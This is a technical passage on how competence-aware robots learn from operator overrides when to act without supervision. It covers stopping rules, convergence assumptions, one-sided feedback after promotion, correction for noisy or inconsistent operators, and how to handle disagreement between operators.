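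Stopping seems reasonable in that case, but the same rule can stop too early. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013; first published in 1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, studied it in systems for medical diagnosis. A system that values one test at a time may stop although two tests together would be worth their cost. In their model, a person should act on a hypothesis when its probability is greater than

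*C* / (*C* + *B*)

where *C* is the cost of acting if the hypothesis is false and *B* is the benefit if it is true.

Suppose an operator is deciding whether to stop watching a robot open a door. Not watching saves the operator 1 per attempt if the robot is good enough to go unwatched, and loses 99 if it is not, so the operator should stop watching only when the probability that it is good enough exceeds 0.99. Suppose that probability is now 0.9. Under the error rates used earlier, an attempt without an override is 3.2 times as likely if the robot is good enough as if it is not. One such attempt raises the probability to 0.966, a second to 0.989, and a third to 0.997, which is finally above the threshold. There is a 77 percent chance that the next three attempts will all pass without an override and justify the change. A rule that looks only one response ahead still values the next attempt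 at zero, because no single response can change the decision.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) credits Radner and Stiglitz (1984) with the observation that the first bit of information may be worth nothing. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, report a related result about finding the best of several options with a limited number of measurements. When many options look identical, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure all of them equally. The delivery robot's task is different because it needs a decision for every door. It may still do better to concentrate its supervised attempts, because splitting 18 of them between two doors leaves both short of the 0.15 threshold.

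When no single test seems worthwhile, Heckerman and colleagues calculate the value of a group of tests together. The robot could likewise calculate the combined value of its next 18 attempts at a door before giving up. A simpler solution is to fix the number of attempts in advance instead of using the one-step value.

### What the convergence theorem requires

The main theoretical result of Basich and colleagues is that a robot using gated exploration and this stopping rule will eventually act at its competence in every situation. This is because the estimates converge, as described earlier, which lets the robot calculate the right costs. Every step towards the right level also has some chance of being drawn and allowed, so the robot eventually gets permission to use that level. The theorem does not specify how many responses this takes.

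The proof also assumes that the robot's estimates are accurate by the time another response has little value. Accurate estimates make further responses nearly worthless, but one more response can also be worthless while the robot is still uncertain, as in the door example, so a robot that applied the stopping rule literally could settle on the wrong level.

The theorem treats responses as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Real responses are unlikely to be independent, because an operator who has just had a scare at one door may override the next five attempts. The distribution may not be fixed either. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* proposes that people hold a more competent robot to a higher standard. If they do, the operator's responses will change as the robot builds up a record.

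Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed distribution implies an operator who knows the robot well from the start. They argue that if the robot's abilities don't change, the operator's responses will eventually settle and later data will outweigh early mistakes. This is true in the long run but can take many attempts. If a nervous operator overrides 10 of the first 20 attempts and then never again, an override rate estimated from counts needs another 47 attempts to fall below 0.15.

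The robot must also keep receiving responses in every cell. This conflicts with the purpose of learning, since the campus robot stopped visiting some cells once it had learned its operator's preferences.

Finally, there must be a path of permitted levels from the robot's starting level to the right one. Consider an operator who answers requests from a desk and would trust the robot to open a light door alone, but has no time to watch it do so. The robot asks for supervised autonomy and the operator refuses. The robot never asks for unsupervised autonomy, because that level isn't adjacent to any it may use. A designer could solve this by removing supervised autonomy from this operator's set of levels, which would make verified and unsupervised autonomy adjacent. But the robot would then open the door unwatched without ever having opened it under supervision.

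Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem does not limit how many mistakes the robot makes while it learns. This is acceptable if the mistakes are refused requests, but not if they are injuries. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies learners that must avoid irreparable mistakes and can ask a mentor what to do. It considers the total probability of a catastrophe, because a low average rate can be misleading. For example, a risk of one in a thousand per delivery gives a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 deliveries.

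They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. However, the rate of asking and the learner's extra risk compared with the mentor can both fall to zero if the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in similar situations, and the mentor follows a fixed policy of a kind that is learnable when catastrophe isn't possible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where the learner's actions can have permanent effects. This suggests that the delivery robot should be permitted to open a door unsupervised only if the door is similar to those the operator has already judged, and should ask at any other door.

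### How quickly simulated robots learned

The theorem does not establish how fast the system learns, so that has to be measured in experiments. Basich and colleagues ran three simulated experiments with ten trials each in 2020, and repeated the obstacle-passing task with a different design in 2022.

| Simulation | Feedback signals | Level-optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Campus robot, one fixed route (2020) | About 275 | Nearly 100% of the situations it could still encounter |
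| Campus robot, random deliveries (2020) | About 375 | Nearly 100% of the situations it encountered |
| Car passing an obstacle (2020) | Under 60 | Nearly 90% |
| Car passing an obstacle (2022) | Slightly over 100 | 100% of reachable situations |

Level-optimality is the share of situations in which the robot acts at its competence. Because software provided all the feedback, the ten trials show how much the results vary with chance events in the simulation, but not how much they would vary between people.

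In the 2022 obstacle-passing experiment, a situation consisted of the car's position, the position of any oncoming vehicle, and whether that vehicle had given way. The car could wait, edge out to see better, or go. From the start, it could hand over to the driver or act under supervision, but it needed permission to act unsupervised. Basich and colleagues attribute the relatively slow learning to the strict threshold of 0.05. The average cost of passing the obstacle came close to its minimum before the car had learned the right level of autonomy for every situation, since some situations rarely arise. Level-optimality over the full set of situations never reached 100 percent because the car didn't visit all of them.

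The hundred signals were all overrides. In a real car, a driver would have to take the wheel about 100 times during a manoeuvre in the oncoming lane, and also watch all the attempts that needed no correction. Few drivers would accept this for a single type of obstacle on a single type of road, so it would make more sense to collect most of these responses in a driving simulator.

Level-optimality measures how well the robot's choice of autonomy level matches the preferences programmed into the simulated operator, so a high score also doesn't mean that the robot is safe. In the obstacle task, the operator objected if the car went when it couldn't see oncoming traffic, so a car that learned this rule was also more careful. If the operator had been programmed to accept blind overtaking, the car could have reached 100 percent by overtaking blindly. A safety evaluation would have to count collisions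 and near misses separately.

### Why a wrong promotion can last

Wrongly allowing a robot to work unsupervised can be harder to correct than wrongly keeping it under supervision. The supervised robot still receives human responses that can correct the mistake, but promoting it can remove the data needed to reverse the decision, because an unsupervised robot receives few responses or none.

Suppose an attentive operator would override 30 percent of attempts at a certain door. With a uniform prior, five attempts without an override bring the posterior mean to 0.143, just below the 0.15 threshold. About one in six such doors will have no overrides in the first five attempts (0.7⁵ = 0.17). The operator then stops watching and the estimate stays at 0.143, although the true rate is twice as high. If the designer instead waits until the upper bound is below 0.15, the robot needs 18 attempts without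 an override, and the chance that the first 18 all go that way is about 1 in 600.

The mistake can even look like a success in the log. If the software records 95 unsupervised attempts as "no feedback" and counts them with the five supervised ones, the estimated override rate falls to 1/102, or about 0.01. Nobody watched those 95 attempts, so they belong in a separate cell.

Theorists call this kind of one-sided feedback *apple tasting*. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) analyses a version in which a learner predicts 1 or 0 in each round but finds out the correct answer only after predicting 1. A spam filter has this problem because users rarely check the spam folder. For the delivery robot, predicting 1 means having the operator watch. Doing so unnecessarily wastes time but produces a label, while failing to do so when necessary produces none.

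If the learner always finds out the answer, and one rule from a learnable class fits every case, the number of mistakes has a fixed limit however long the learner runs. Chase and Mehalel prove that the same classes are learnable with one-sided feedback, but for many of them the number of mistakes keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds then lead to about twice as many mistakes. The rate of mistakes still falls, but only because the learner sometimes predicts 1 and so collects new labels. A robot that never returns to supervision after a promotion stops collecting these labels and loses the improvement that depends on them.

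Their results also favour random checks over predictable ones. When even the best rule makes some mistakes, as it would with an inconsistent operator, a randomised learner can do much better in the worst case than a predictable one. With 10,000 rounds and a best rule that makes 100 mistakes, the bounds are on the order of 1,000 mistakes for a predictable learner and 200 for a randomised one, ignoring constants and logarithms. These bounds assume an adversary who exploits predictable behaviour. A door isn't an adversary, but checking it only on Mondays at nine would still miss a crowd that gathers at lunchtime. The bounds also treat all mistakes as equal, so they don't determine how often to check a door where a mistake could hurt someone.

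In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also chooses which case to judge next. A delivery robot could likewise choose to visit doors where its competence is uncertain while an operator is available to watch.

Occasional checks can still be slow to reveal a wrong promotion. If the operator watches a random 5 percent of attempts at the door and the true override rate is 30 percent, the first override comes after about 67 attempts on average. By then, about 20 attempts would have warranted an override. Checking half of the attempts at first and fewer later would cut the average wait to about seven attempts, provided the rate stayed at half until the first override. Scheduled re-checks can also catch later changes in the operator or the robot.

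Gated exploration never removes a level, so a designer also has to decide what happens when an operator overrides the robot during a check. The safest rule is to return the door to supervised autonomy immediately and require a new series of attempts before the robot may ask again. The outcome log can trigger the same response without an operator, for instance when the robot touches something or takes twice as long as usual to open the door.

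## When one operator's responses are inconsistent

An operator may approve a request at a door and refuse what looks like the same request a day later. Suppose the delivery robot has asked one operator 20 times for permission to open a closed door of medium weight, and the operator approved ten requests and refused ten. A refusal rate of 0.5 is far too high to justify more autonomy, but whether the robot belongs at a low level of autonomy depends on why the answers differ.

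### Slips, borderline cases and missing features

The operator may have slipped, for instance by tapping the wrong button or answering without reading the request. Slips can happen at any door, even one where the right answer is obvious.

The doors may also be borderline cases for this operator. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, an operator has a 50 percent chance of stepping in when the expected improvement equals the effort of taking over. The chance rises to 98 percent when the improvement exceeds the effort by 2 units and drops to 2 percent when it falls short by 2 units. Mixed responses near the threshold aren't mistakes, because the operator sees stepping in and holding back as about equally good.

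Finally, the operator may see something the robot doesn't record. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors. An operator who knows this approves every push door and refuses every pull door. If the robot doesn't record how doors open, these correct answers look random. The missing information can also be about something that happened earlier. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when progress has stalled, so an operator may accept one push at a door and override an identical push that follows ten seconds without movement.

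Showing the operator the same case again helps to separate these causes:

| Cause | Response to the same case shown again | Where responses are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and inattention | Occasionally different | Everywhere, including obvious cases |
| Borderline judgement | Often different | Between clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases |
| Missing feature | The same | Wherever the robot lumps different cases together |

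In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched each of 100 videos of robot failures five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The videos were identical each time, so a missing feature of the scene can't explain the differences.

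Because the study measured only timing and every video showed a failure, it doesn't establish how often an operator accepts an action on one day and objects to it on another.

### Two definitions of consistency

Researchers modelled unreliable feedback before competence-aware systems existed. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes Advise, a method that treats a trainer's "right" or "wrong" as correct with a fixed probability. With simulated feedback, Advise outperformed methods that did not allow for trainer error. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) compared the effects of the frequency and consistency of a trainer's advice. Consistency mattered much more, and when it was poor, extra advice made the results slightly worse.

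In their 2022 paper, Basich and colleagues call an operator ε-consistent if the probability of the correct signal is at least ε in every situation and for every action:

λᴴ(correct signal | *s*, *a*) ≥ ε

The correct signal is the one the operator's own rule calls for. An operator who always refuses because they wrongly believe the robot can't open doors is therefore consistent.

In the 2020 paper, Basich and colleagues instead define ε as an upper limit on the probability that the operator answers two identical queries differently, and assume that it is much smaller than 1. A reliable operator therefore has a high ε in the 2022 paper and a low one in the 2020 paper. Subtracting one ε from 1 doesn't give the other, because an operator who is right with probability *q* gives two different answers with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.18 rather than 0.1 when *q* is 0.9. From here on, consistency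 has the 2022 meaning.

The 2022 definition sets a minimum for all situations, so a single borderline door can determine an operator's consistency figure. An operator who is right 98 percent of the time at light and heavy doors, but evenly split at medium ones, is only 0.5-consistent. A single figure therefore describes slips better than it describes borderline judgements.

### The navigation experiment

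Basich and colleagues tested the effect of operator consistency in their 2022 navigation simulation. The car drove between random locations on a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts, with four simulated operators. Three had a fixed consistency of 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0. The fourth started at 0.6 and gained 0.1 after each route, to represent a person getting to know the car.

All four operators applied the same if-then rules about when to object. An operator with a consistency of 0.8 followed the rules for 80 percent of responses and chose a signal at random for the other 20 percent. With two possible signals, half of the random choices are correct, so this operator gave the correct response 90 percent of the time.

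With all four operators, the car reached full level-optimality in the situations it could encounter. It needed about twice as many signals with the 0.8 operator as with the others.

The good result for the improving operator is less impressive than it looks, because this operator was perfectly consistent from the fifth route on. The shares of random responses on the first four routes (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1) add up to one route's worth. Over 100 routes, the 0.9 operator would produce ten routes' worth and the 0.8 operator twenty. The early routes probably involved more signals than later ones, which would make the difference smaller, but still large. The operator's rules also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tests falling noise, not how the car would cope with an operator whose opinion of it changes.

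Learning helped despite the noise. On one fixed route with the 0.9 operator, the car needed fewer than 40 signals to bring its average cost well below that of a car that ignored likely overrides. Results with the other operators were very similar. Over 100 random routes, the car that didn't learn kept needing feedback at a constant rate. By the hundredth route, the car that learned tended to avoid downtown Amherst and the university, which had many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads.

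### What noise does to the permission threshold

Noise puts a floor under the override rate, which makes the simulation's 0.15 threshold for unsupervised driving harder to meet. If *c* is the operator's consistency and the remaining responses are random between two signals, then:

override rate for an acceptable action = (1 − *c*) / 2

override rate for an unacceptable action = (1 + *c*) / 2

The figures in the table are calculated by applying these formulas to the published settings. Basich and colleagues don't report these figures. The last column assumes a uniform prior and an operator who overrides acceptable actions at exactly the expected rate.

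| Consistency | Override rate, acceptable action | Override rate, unacceptable action | Below 0.15 in the long run? | Trials for a 95% upper bound below 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Yes | 39 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Yes | About 150 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | No | Never |

With consistency fixed at 0.6, more data only bring the estimate closer to 0.20, so even a robot that makes no mistakes never gets the permission. The break-even consistency is 0.7, or 0.9 for the stricter threshold of 0.05 in the obstacle-passing simulation.

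With an operator whose consistency is 0.8, the robot eventually passes, but chance overrides can delay this for a long time. Over 20 attempts at an acceptable action, this operator has a 32 percent chance of overriding the robot at least three times, an observed rate of 0.15 or more. The chance is 8 percent for an operator with a consistency of 0.9. This difference may partly explain why the car needed twice as many signals with the 0.8 operator.

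Noise can also make a robot attempt manoeuvres it should hand over. With the costs used earlier, the planner chooses supervision over handing over whenever the override rate is below 90 percent. An operator with a consistency of 0.6 overrides only 80 percent of unacceptable attempts, so the planner has the robot attempt, under supervision, a manoeuvre that the operator's own rule forbids.

Raising the permission threshold to 0.25 would help a robot with a careless operator, but it would be too lax for a careful operator who overrides 20 percent of attempts for good reasons. A designer who knows how often the operator makes mistakes can correct the estimate instead.

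### Correcting for known noise

Research on learning from unreliable labels provides a general formula. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) describes the noise by a matrix *T*, whose entries give the probability that a case with one correct label receives another. Inverting the matrix recovers the correct probabilities:

true label probabilities = *T*⁻¹ × observed label probabilities

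With two signals, the formula needs only the two error rates of the basic noise model: *f* for needless overrides and *m* for missed ones. Let *r* be the observed override rate and *t* the share of attempts that the operator's own rule says to override. Then:

*r* = *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*

*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

For the operator with a consistency of 0.6, both error rates are 0.2. Correcting for these errors changes an observed override rate of 0.20 to 0, 0.35 to 0.25, and 0.80 to 1.

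People are unlikely to make both mistakes equally often, and the difference matters. Here is what an observed override rate of 0.20 means for three operators:

| Operator | Needless overrides, *f* | Missed overrides, *m* | Corrected rate, *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both mistakes equally often | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Watches, but misses some problems | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Looks at the screen half the time | 0.025 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

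The robot may therefore be doing nothing wrong, or it may need an override in more than half of its attempts. Ignoring missed overrides is the more dangerous error because it makes the robot seem more competent than it is.

A designer should correct the upper bound as well as the estimate. Suppose the 0.6 operator overrides 20 of 100 attempts. With a uniform prior, the upper bound on the observed rate is about 0.27, and correcting it gives about 0.12. This is below the 0.15 threshold, so the robot passes, which it could never have done without the correction.

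The correction also magnifies chance variation, because it divides by 1 − *f* − *m*. For the operator who looks at the screen half the time, that divisor is 0.325, so a margin of 0.05 in the observed rate becomes about 0.15 in the corrected one. If *f* and *m* add up to 1, the responses carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Like most methods of this kind, the formula also assumes that the error rates are the same in every situation. If an operator can't see the far side of some doors, it needs a separate miss rate for those doors.

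### Estimating the error rates

A log with one response per case isn't enough to estimate *f* and *m*. *Dual T* (2020) points out that noisy labels don't determine the noise matrix without some knowledge of the correct labels. For example, a 20 percent override rate could come from an operator who never errs and objects to a fifth of attempts, or from one who objects to nothing but takes over by mistake a fifth of the time.

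A designer can obtain some correct labels by letting the operator review recordings without time pressure and comparing these judgements with the original responses. Another solution is to have the operator judge the same cases more than once. If both kinds of mistake are equally likely, two responses per case are enough. Let *d* be the share of pairs in which the two responses differ, and *e* the error rate:

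*d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

*e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2

If 18 of 100 pairs differ, the error rate is (1 − 0.8) / 2, or 10 percent.

If the two error rates differ, the designer needs three responses per case. Let *P*₁ be the probability that a single response is an override, *P*₂ the probability that two responses to the same case are both overrides, and *P*₃ the probability that all three are. Two intermediate values follow:

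*A* = (*P*₃ − *P*₁*P*₂) / (*P*₂ − *P*₁²)

*B* = *A* × *P*₁ − *P*₂

The two solutions of *x*² − *Ax* + *B* = 0 are the override probabilities for acceptable and unacceptable cases. For example, if *P*₁ is 0.245, *P*₂ is 0.149 and *P*₃ is 0.103, the solutions are about 0.05 and 0.70. If the operator overrides unacceptable cases more often than acceptable ones, *f* is 0.05 and *m* is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Estimating *f* and *m* this way takes hundreds of cases, because small errors in the three probabilities change the result considerably.

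*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) avoids asking three times by comparing each case's label with those of the two most similar cases. For the delivery robot, this works only if the recorded features capture what matters to the operator. Otherwise, a push door and a pull door would count as similar, and correct responses to them would look like noise.

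Real repeats can also make the estimated error rate too low, because an operator can make the same mistake each time. An operator who remembers the first answer may repeat it, and one who can't see a collision will miss it every time. Spacing the repeats several days apart helps with memory, but it doesn't help when the operator's view is blocked.

In their 2018 study of blind spots, Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated the noise with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which uses several labels per situation. It first guesses the correct label for each situation by averaging the labels given. It then estimates the error rates from these guesses and revises the guesses by weighting each label according to those rates, repeating these two steps until the results settle. Where the researchers knew that one kind of error couldn't occur, they fixed its rate at zero. A designer could do the same for needless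 overrides if the operator had to confirm each override.

Zhang and colleagues' method learns the range of outcomes that may follow each action, including interventions, without estimating the noise. It favours actions whose worse outcomes are still fairly good. In a simulated box-arranging task, where people decided when to intervene, it succeeded in 94 percent of attempts and clearly outperformed RLIF, which learns from the same signals. The method helps a robot choose actions, but it doesn't produce the corrected override rate that a permission decision needs.

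### Telling noise from a missing feature

Correcting for noise cannot solve the problem of the push and pull doors. If both error rates are equal, an observed refusal rate of 0.5 stays at 0.5 after correction, however noisy the operator is. Weighing approvals against refusals doesn't help either. If each response is right 90 percent of the time, an approval multiplies the odds that the action is acceptable by nine and a refusal divides them by nine, so ten of each cancel out.

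But such a record is very unlikely if the operator is that reliable and the same answer is correct every time. The operator would have to make at least ten mistakes in 20 responses:

P(10 or more mistakes) = sum over *k* from 10 to 20 of C(20, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000007

C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses out of 20. The probability is about 7 in a million, whether the correct answer is approval or refusal. The remedy is then to add a feature, such as whether the door opens by pushing or pulling.

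*Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2021) adds a similar test to a competence-aware robot. The robot looks for a missing feature only if it can't predict any signal with confidence and the recorded responses would be improbable whichever signal were correct. The second condition prevents false alarms from small samples. If an operator is right 90 percent of the time and no feature is missing, two responses will disagree 18 percent of the time, but four or more out of ten will be wrong only 1.3 percent of the time. A robot that tests hundreds of cells needs a limit stricter than 1.3 percent, or it will flag several by chance.

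The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If the operator is right only 70 percent of the time, the chance of ten or more mistakes in 20 rises from 7 in a million to almost 5 percent. A designer who underestimates the error rate will therefore conclude that the model is missing features when it isn't.

Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, when they tried to infer from an agent's mistakes which features it couldn't see. The simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it was colour-blind and took some actions at random. When 30 percent of its actions were random and the model allowed for only 1 percent, the model attributed some of the random mistakes to additional blind spots. Estimating the noise as well improved the inferences about blind spots, but the noise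 estimate itself was poor. For an agent with 10 percent random actions, the model's most likely value was 40 percent, the highest value allowed. Here the robot interpreting the responses lacks the feature, rather than the agent being observed, but the statistical problem is much the same. This is a good reason to estimate the operator's error rate separately, using repeated cases.

The test can't distinguish a missing feature from a borderline judgement, because an operator who is undecided about medium-weight doors may also give ten approvals and ten refusals. The designer can check whether any unused feature separates the approvals from the refusals in data held back from training. If none does, the operator can judge recordings of the same attempts again. If the answers change, that suggests a borderline judgement. If they stay the same, that suggests the operator is using something the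 robot's sensors don't capture.

In a simulated campus test, Basich and colleagues used an operator with a consistency of 0.95. At first, the robot's planner used only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open or closed. Over 200 deliveries, the robot added all four missing features that it could detect: door size, how doors open, visibility at crosswalks, and the time of day, which stood in for pedestrian traffic. In one building, door colour matched door size perfectly, so the robot could have added colour instead. With the new features, it reached almost 100 percent level-optimality across the map. A robot that did not search for missing features stayed near its starting level of 93 percent and needed feedback at a constant rate. Its starting level was high only because most of the map had no obstacles.

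The researchers also tried the method on a small wheeled robot in a course with push and pull doors. After adding door type as a feature, the robot avoided the pull door where it had needed help but still tried another pull door, because it couldn't yet tell with confidence whether the operator objected to all pull doors or only to the first one. After a further refusal, it took a longer route that used only push doors. A single demonstration with a few doors doesn't show how often the method would mistake a real operator's slips for a missing feature.

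## When operators disagree

Ten approvals and ten refusals at the same door could also come from two consistent operators, one who always approves and one who always refuses. If the log doesn't include who was on duty, their disagreement looks like noise. Recording the operator's identity explains the mixed answers, but it doesn't settle whose answers should determine what the robot may do.

### Two drivers in the same car

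The overrides from the prototype car suggest that two trained safety drivers can differ in this way. The car either drove under supervision or handed over control completely, and an override meant that the driver braked or accelerated while the car was driving. For each driver, Basich and colleagues calculated the correlation between 11 features of the situation and three override signals, which makes 33 correlations per driver. They number the features without naming them. These are some of the results:

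| Feature and signal | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 4, signal 1 | 0.375 | 0.384 |
| Feature 5, signal 1 | −0.379 | −0.372 |
| Feature 3, signal 2 | 0.267 | −0.197 |
| Feature 1, signal 3 | −0.055 | −0.410 |
| Feature 11, signal 3 | −0.168 | −0.549 |

The first two rows are almost the same for both drivers. In the third row, a feature associated with more of one signal for driver 1 was associated with less of it for driver 2.

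Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone, and that it is hard to capture all the features people use because no correlation is larger than 0.4 in either direction. But their table lists correlations of −0.410 and −0.549 for driver 2. The latter means that one feature accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in one signal, so driver 2 was more predictable than the text suggests. The table also gives driver 2 identical figures for features 7 and 8 on all three signals, which may be a copying error.

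The first conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper doesn't give the number of overrides. By a standard approximation, the largest difference between the drivers would need about 40 cases per driver to be statistically significant as a comparison chosen in advance, or about 90 as one picked for being the largest of 33. Different routes or traffic could also have caused some of the differences.

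The obstacle-passing task in the 2022 simulations included three simulated people designed to disagree. "Cautious" takes over in snow, or in rain at night. "Conscientious" takes over when the car keeps a vehicle behind it waiting, and "Rushed" takes over whenever the car stops. Each was paired with a separate car. With the search for missing features switched on, each car reached full or nearly full level-optimality in the situations it visited, using fewer than 50 signals. The simulations didn't test what a car would learn if all three people took turns in it.

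### Novices step in earlier

Experience is one reason operators differ. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel maps. They could step in once per map by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The robot's run was a recording, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they stepped in. The researchers built a failure into each map and timed each intervention relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck there for 10 seconds. They classed 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediates and 5 as experts, based on self-reported experience.

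Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediates (p = 0.0016) and experts (p = 0.0028), who tended to wait until the robot met an obstacle. One expert who stepped in thought afterwards that the robot might have corrected itself if they had waited longer. The map had a larger effect than expertise, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside) of 0.31 compared with 0.10. There was no sign that the effect of expertise differed between maps.

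The p-values probably overstate the evidence. The analysis has 96 residual degrees of freedom, which results from treating all 108 interventions (27 people on four maps) as independent. A patient person is likely to be patient on every map, so the comparison rests on 27 people, only five of them experts.

The researchers also ran the simulation forward from each waypoint. The robot explored more ground after help from experts or intermediates than after help from novices or no help. The difference between novices' help and no help was not significant (p = 0.13). These results are less reliable than the one on timing, because the paper's sums of squares don't yield the test statistics it reports for area.

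Every run contained a failure, so the study measured when people step in rather than how often. But a difference in timing can produce a large difference in override rates. Suppose the delivery robot sometimes pauses at a door to work out a new path, and the lengths of the pauses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 seconds. An operator who takes over after 5 seconds will interrupt 54 percent of the pauses, and one who waits 15 seconds will interrupt 15 percent. The two operators may agree on what the robot can do and differ only in how long they wait.

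### How a pooled rate hides an objector

Suppose operator A works 80 percent of the shifts and overrides 5 percent of attempts at a certain kind of door. Operator B works the rest and overrides 45 percent. If the robot puts all their responses into one profile, then:

pooled override rate = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.13

In 100 attempts, A overrides 4 out of 80 and B overrides 9 out of 20. B works a fifth of the shifts but makes more than two-thirds of the overrides. The combined override rate is 0.13, which is below the 0.15 threshold, so the robot would get permission to open these doors unsupervised, although B objects to nearly half of the attempts on B's shifts.

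Using the upper bound on the rate only delays the problem, since the bound would also fall below 0.15 after about 900 attempts. With these two operators, the pooled rate stays below 0.15 as long as B works less than a quarter of the shifts. If B works half of them, the pooled rate rises to 0.25, although neither the robot nor the operators have changed.

B may be less strict than the log makes it seem. If B works at lunchtime, when the corridors are full, more of the robot's attempts may need an override whoever is watching. A designer should compare the two operators in the same situations, or swap their shifts for a few weeks.

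### Whose profile should the robot use?

The table shows four ways to estimate the override rate from these 100 attempts. It adds operator C, who is new and has supervised three attempts without overriding any.

| Method | A (4 in 80) | B (9 in 20) | C (0 in 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled profile | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| One profile per operator | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Partial pooling | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
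| Strictest operator's profile | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The figures are posterior means. Partial pooling uses a Beta(1, 4) prior, as if earlier operators had averaged 0.2 and varied widely. The other rows use a uniform prior.

A pooled profile uses scarce data efficiently and gives the robot a forecast for C immediately. It is reasonable if the operators respond alike, but the designer has to check that they do.

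Separate profiles give better forecasts of what the person on duty will do. At the costs used earlier, a supervised attempt costs 1.5 on average with A and 5.5 with B, while the pooled rate gives 2.3 for both. *Who Said What* (2017) also reports that modelling each labeller individually improves classification on data sets with several annotators. However, separate profiles need more data. If one operator has to supervise 18 attempts without an override, ten operators have to supervise 180 in total, and those with few shifts might never reach 18.

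Partial pooling uses the same hierarchical model as for similar doors, with operators in place of doors. It leaves A's estimate almost unchanged because A has supervised so many attempts, and changes C's the most. C would need 15 attempts without an override to pass the 0.15 threshold, instead of 18. The reduction is small because these operators vary so much that one operator's record is weak evidence about another's. A team of two or three is also too small for a reliable estimate of how much operators vary, so the result would depend heavily on the prior.

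A coarser solution is to train one model per group, as *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) does with data from 27 participants. It assigns each intermediate participant to the novices or the experts according to performance, and each group's model predicts where a person would send the robot. Each simulated user also gets a typical distance between robot and waypoint, drawn from the group's real distances, so users in the same group still differ. Two groups need far less data than ten profiles, but expertise explained only a modest part of the variation in timing, so a group profile could still be wrong for an unusually nervous expert.

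Following the strictest operator makes sense where a mistake could injure someone, because one person may have noticed a danger that the others missed. But this approach has serious weaknesses. The strictest operator may be the least experienced, and novices' interventions in the tunnel study did not clearly help the robot. An operator can also look strict by chance. If ten operators each have a true override rate of 5 percent and supervise 20 attempts, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one of them overrides three or more, a rate of at least 15 percent. Operators can also object to opposite things. If A overrides the robot for pushing a door while someone is behind it, and B overrides it for waiting until the person has gone, a robot that avoids every objection can't use the door at all.

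The remaining option is a written standard, such as the feedback criteria that Basich and colleagues suggest. It might require operators to step in when the robot has made no progress for 15 seconds or comes within half a metre of a person, and specify who settles disputes. This would remove much of the difference between patient and impatient operators, so the robot's permissions would depend less on who is on shift. But the standard takes work to write and won't cover everything. Operators should still be free to override for reasons it leaves out, and the log should record those reasons.

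A robot can use a different method for each of its two profiles. The feedback profile is a forecast, so it should describe the person on duty, with partial pooling where data are scarce. The autonomy profile concerns permission, and a written standard is a better basis for it than an average over the operators who happened to be working. The designer also has to decide how far each permission extends. Gated exploration assumes a single human authority, so if operator A agrees to unsupervised door opening in the morning, the robot will still have that permission when operator B arrives in the afternoon.

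### Estimating each operator's error rates

To apply a standard, a designer needs to know how often each operator departs from it. The Dawid-Skene algorithm (1979), which Ramakrishnan and colleagues used in their study of blind spots, can estimate this by alternating between guessing the correct labels and estimating the error rates. *DAiSEE* (2016) used it to combine several annotators' ratings of boredom and engagement in video clips. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the underlying model, in which each rater has a separate noise matrix. With two possible responses, this matrix gives each operator a rate of needless overrides, *f*, and a rate of missed overrides, *m*.

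In each round, Bayes' rule turns the current error rates into a new guess for every case:

P(unacceptable | responses) = π*U* / (π*U* + (1 − π)*V*)

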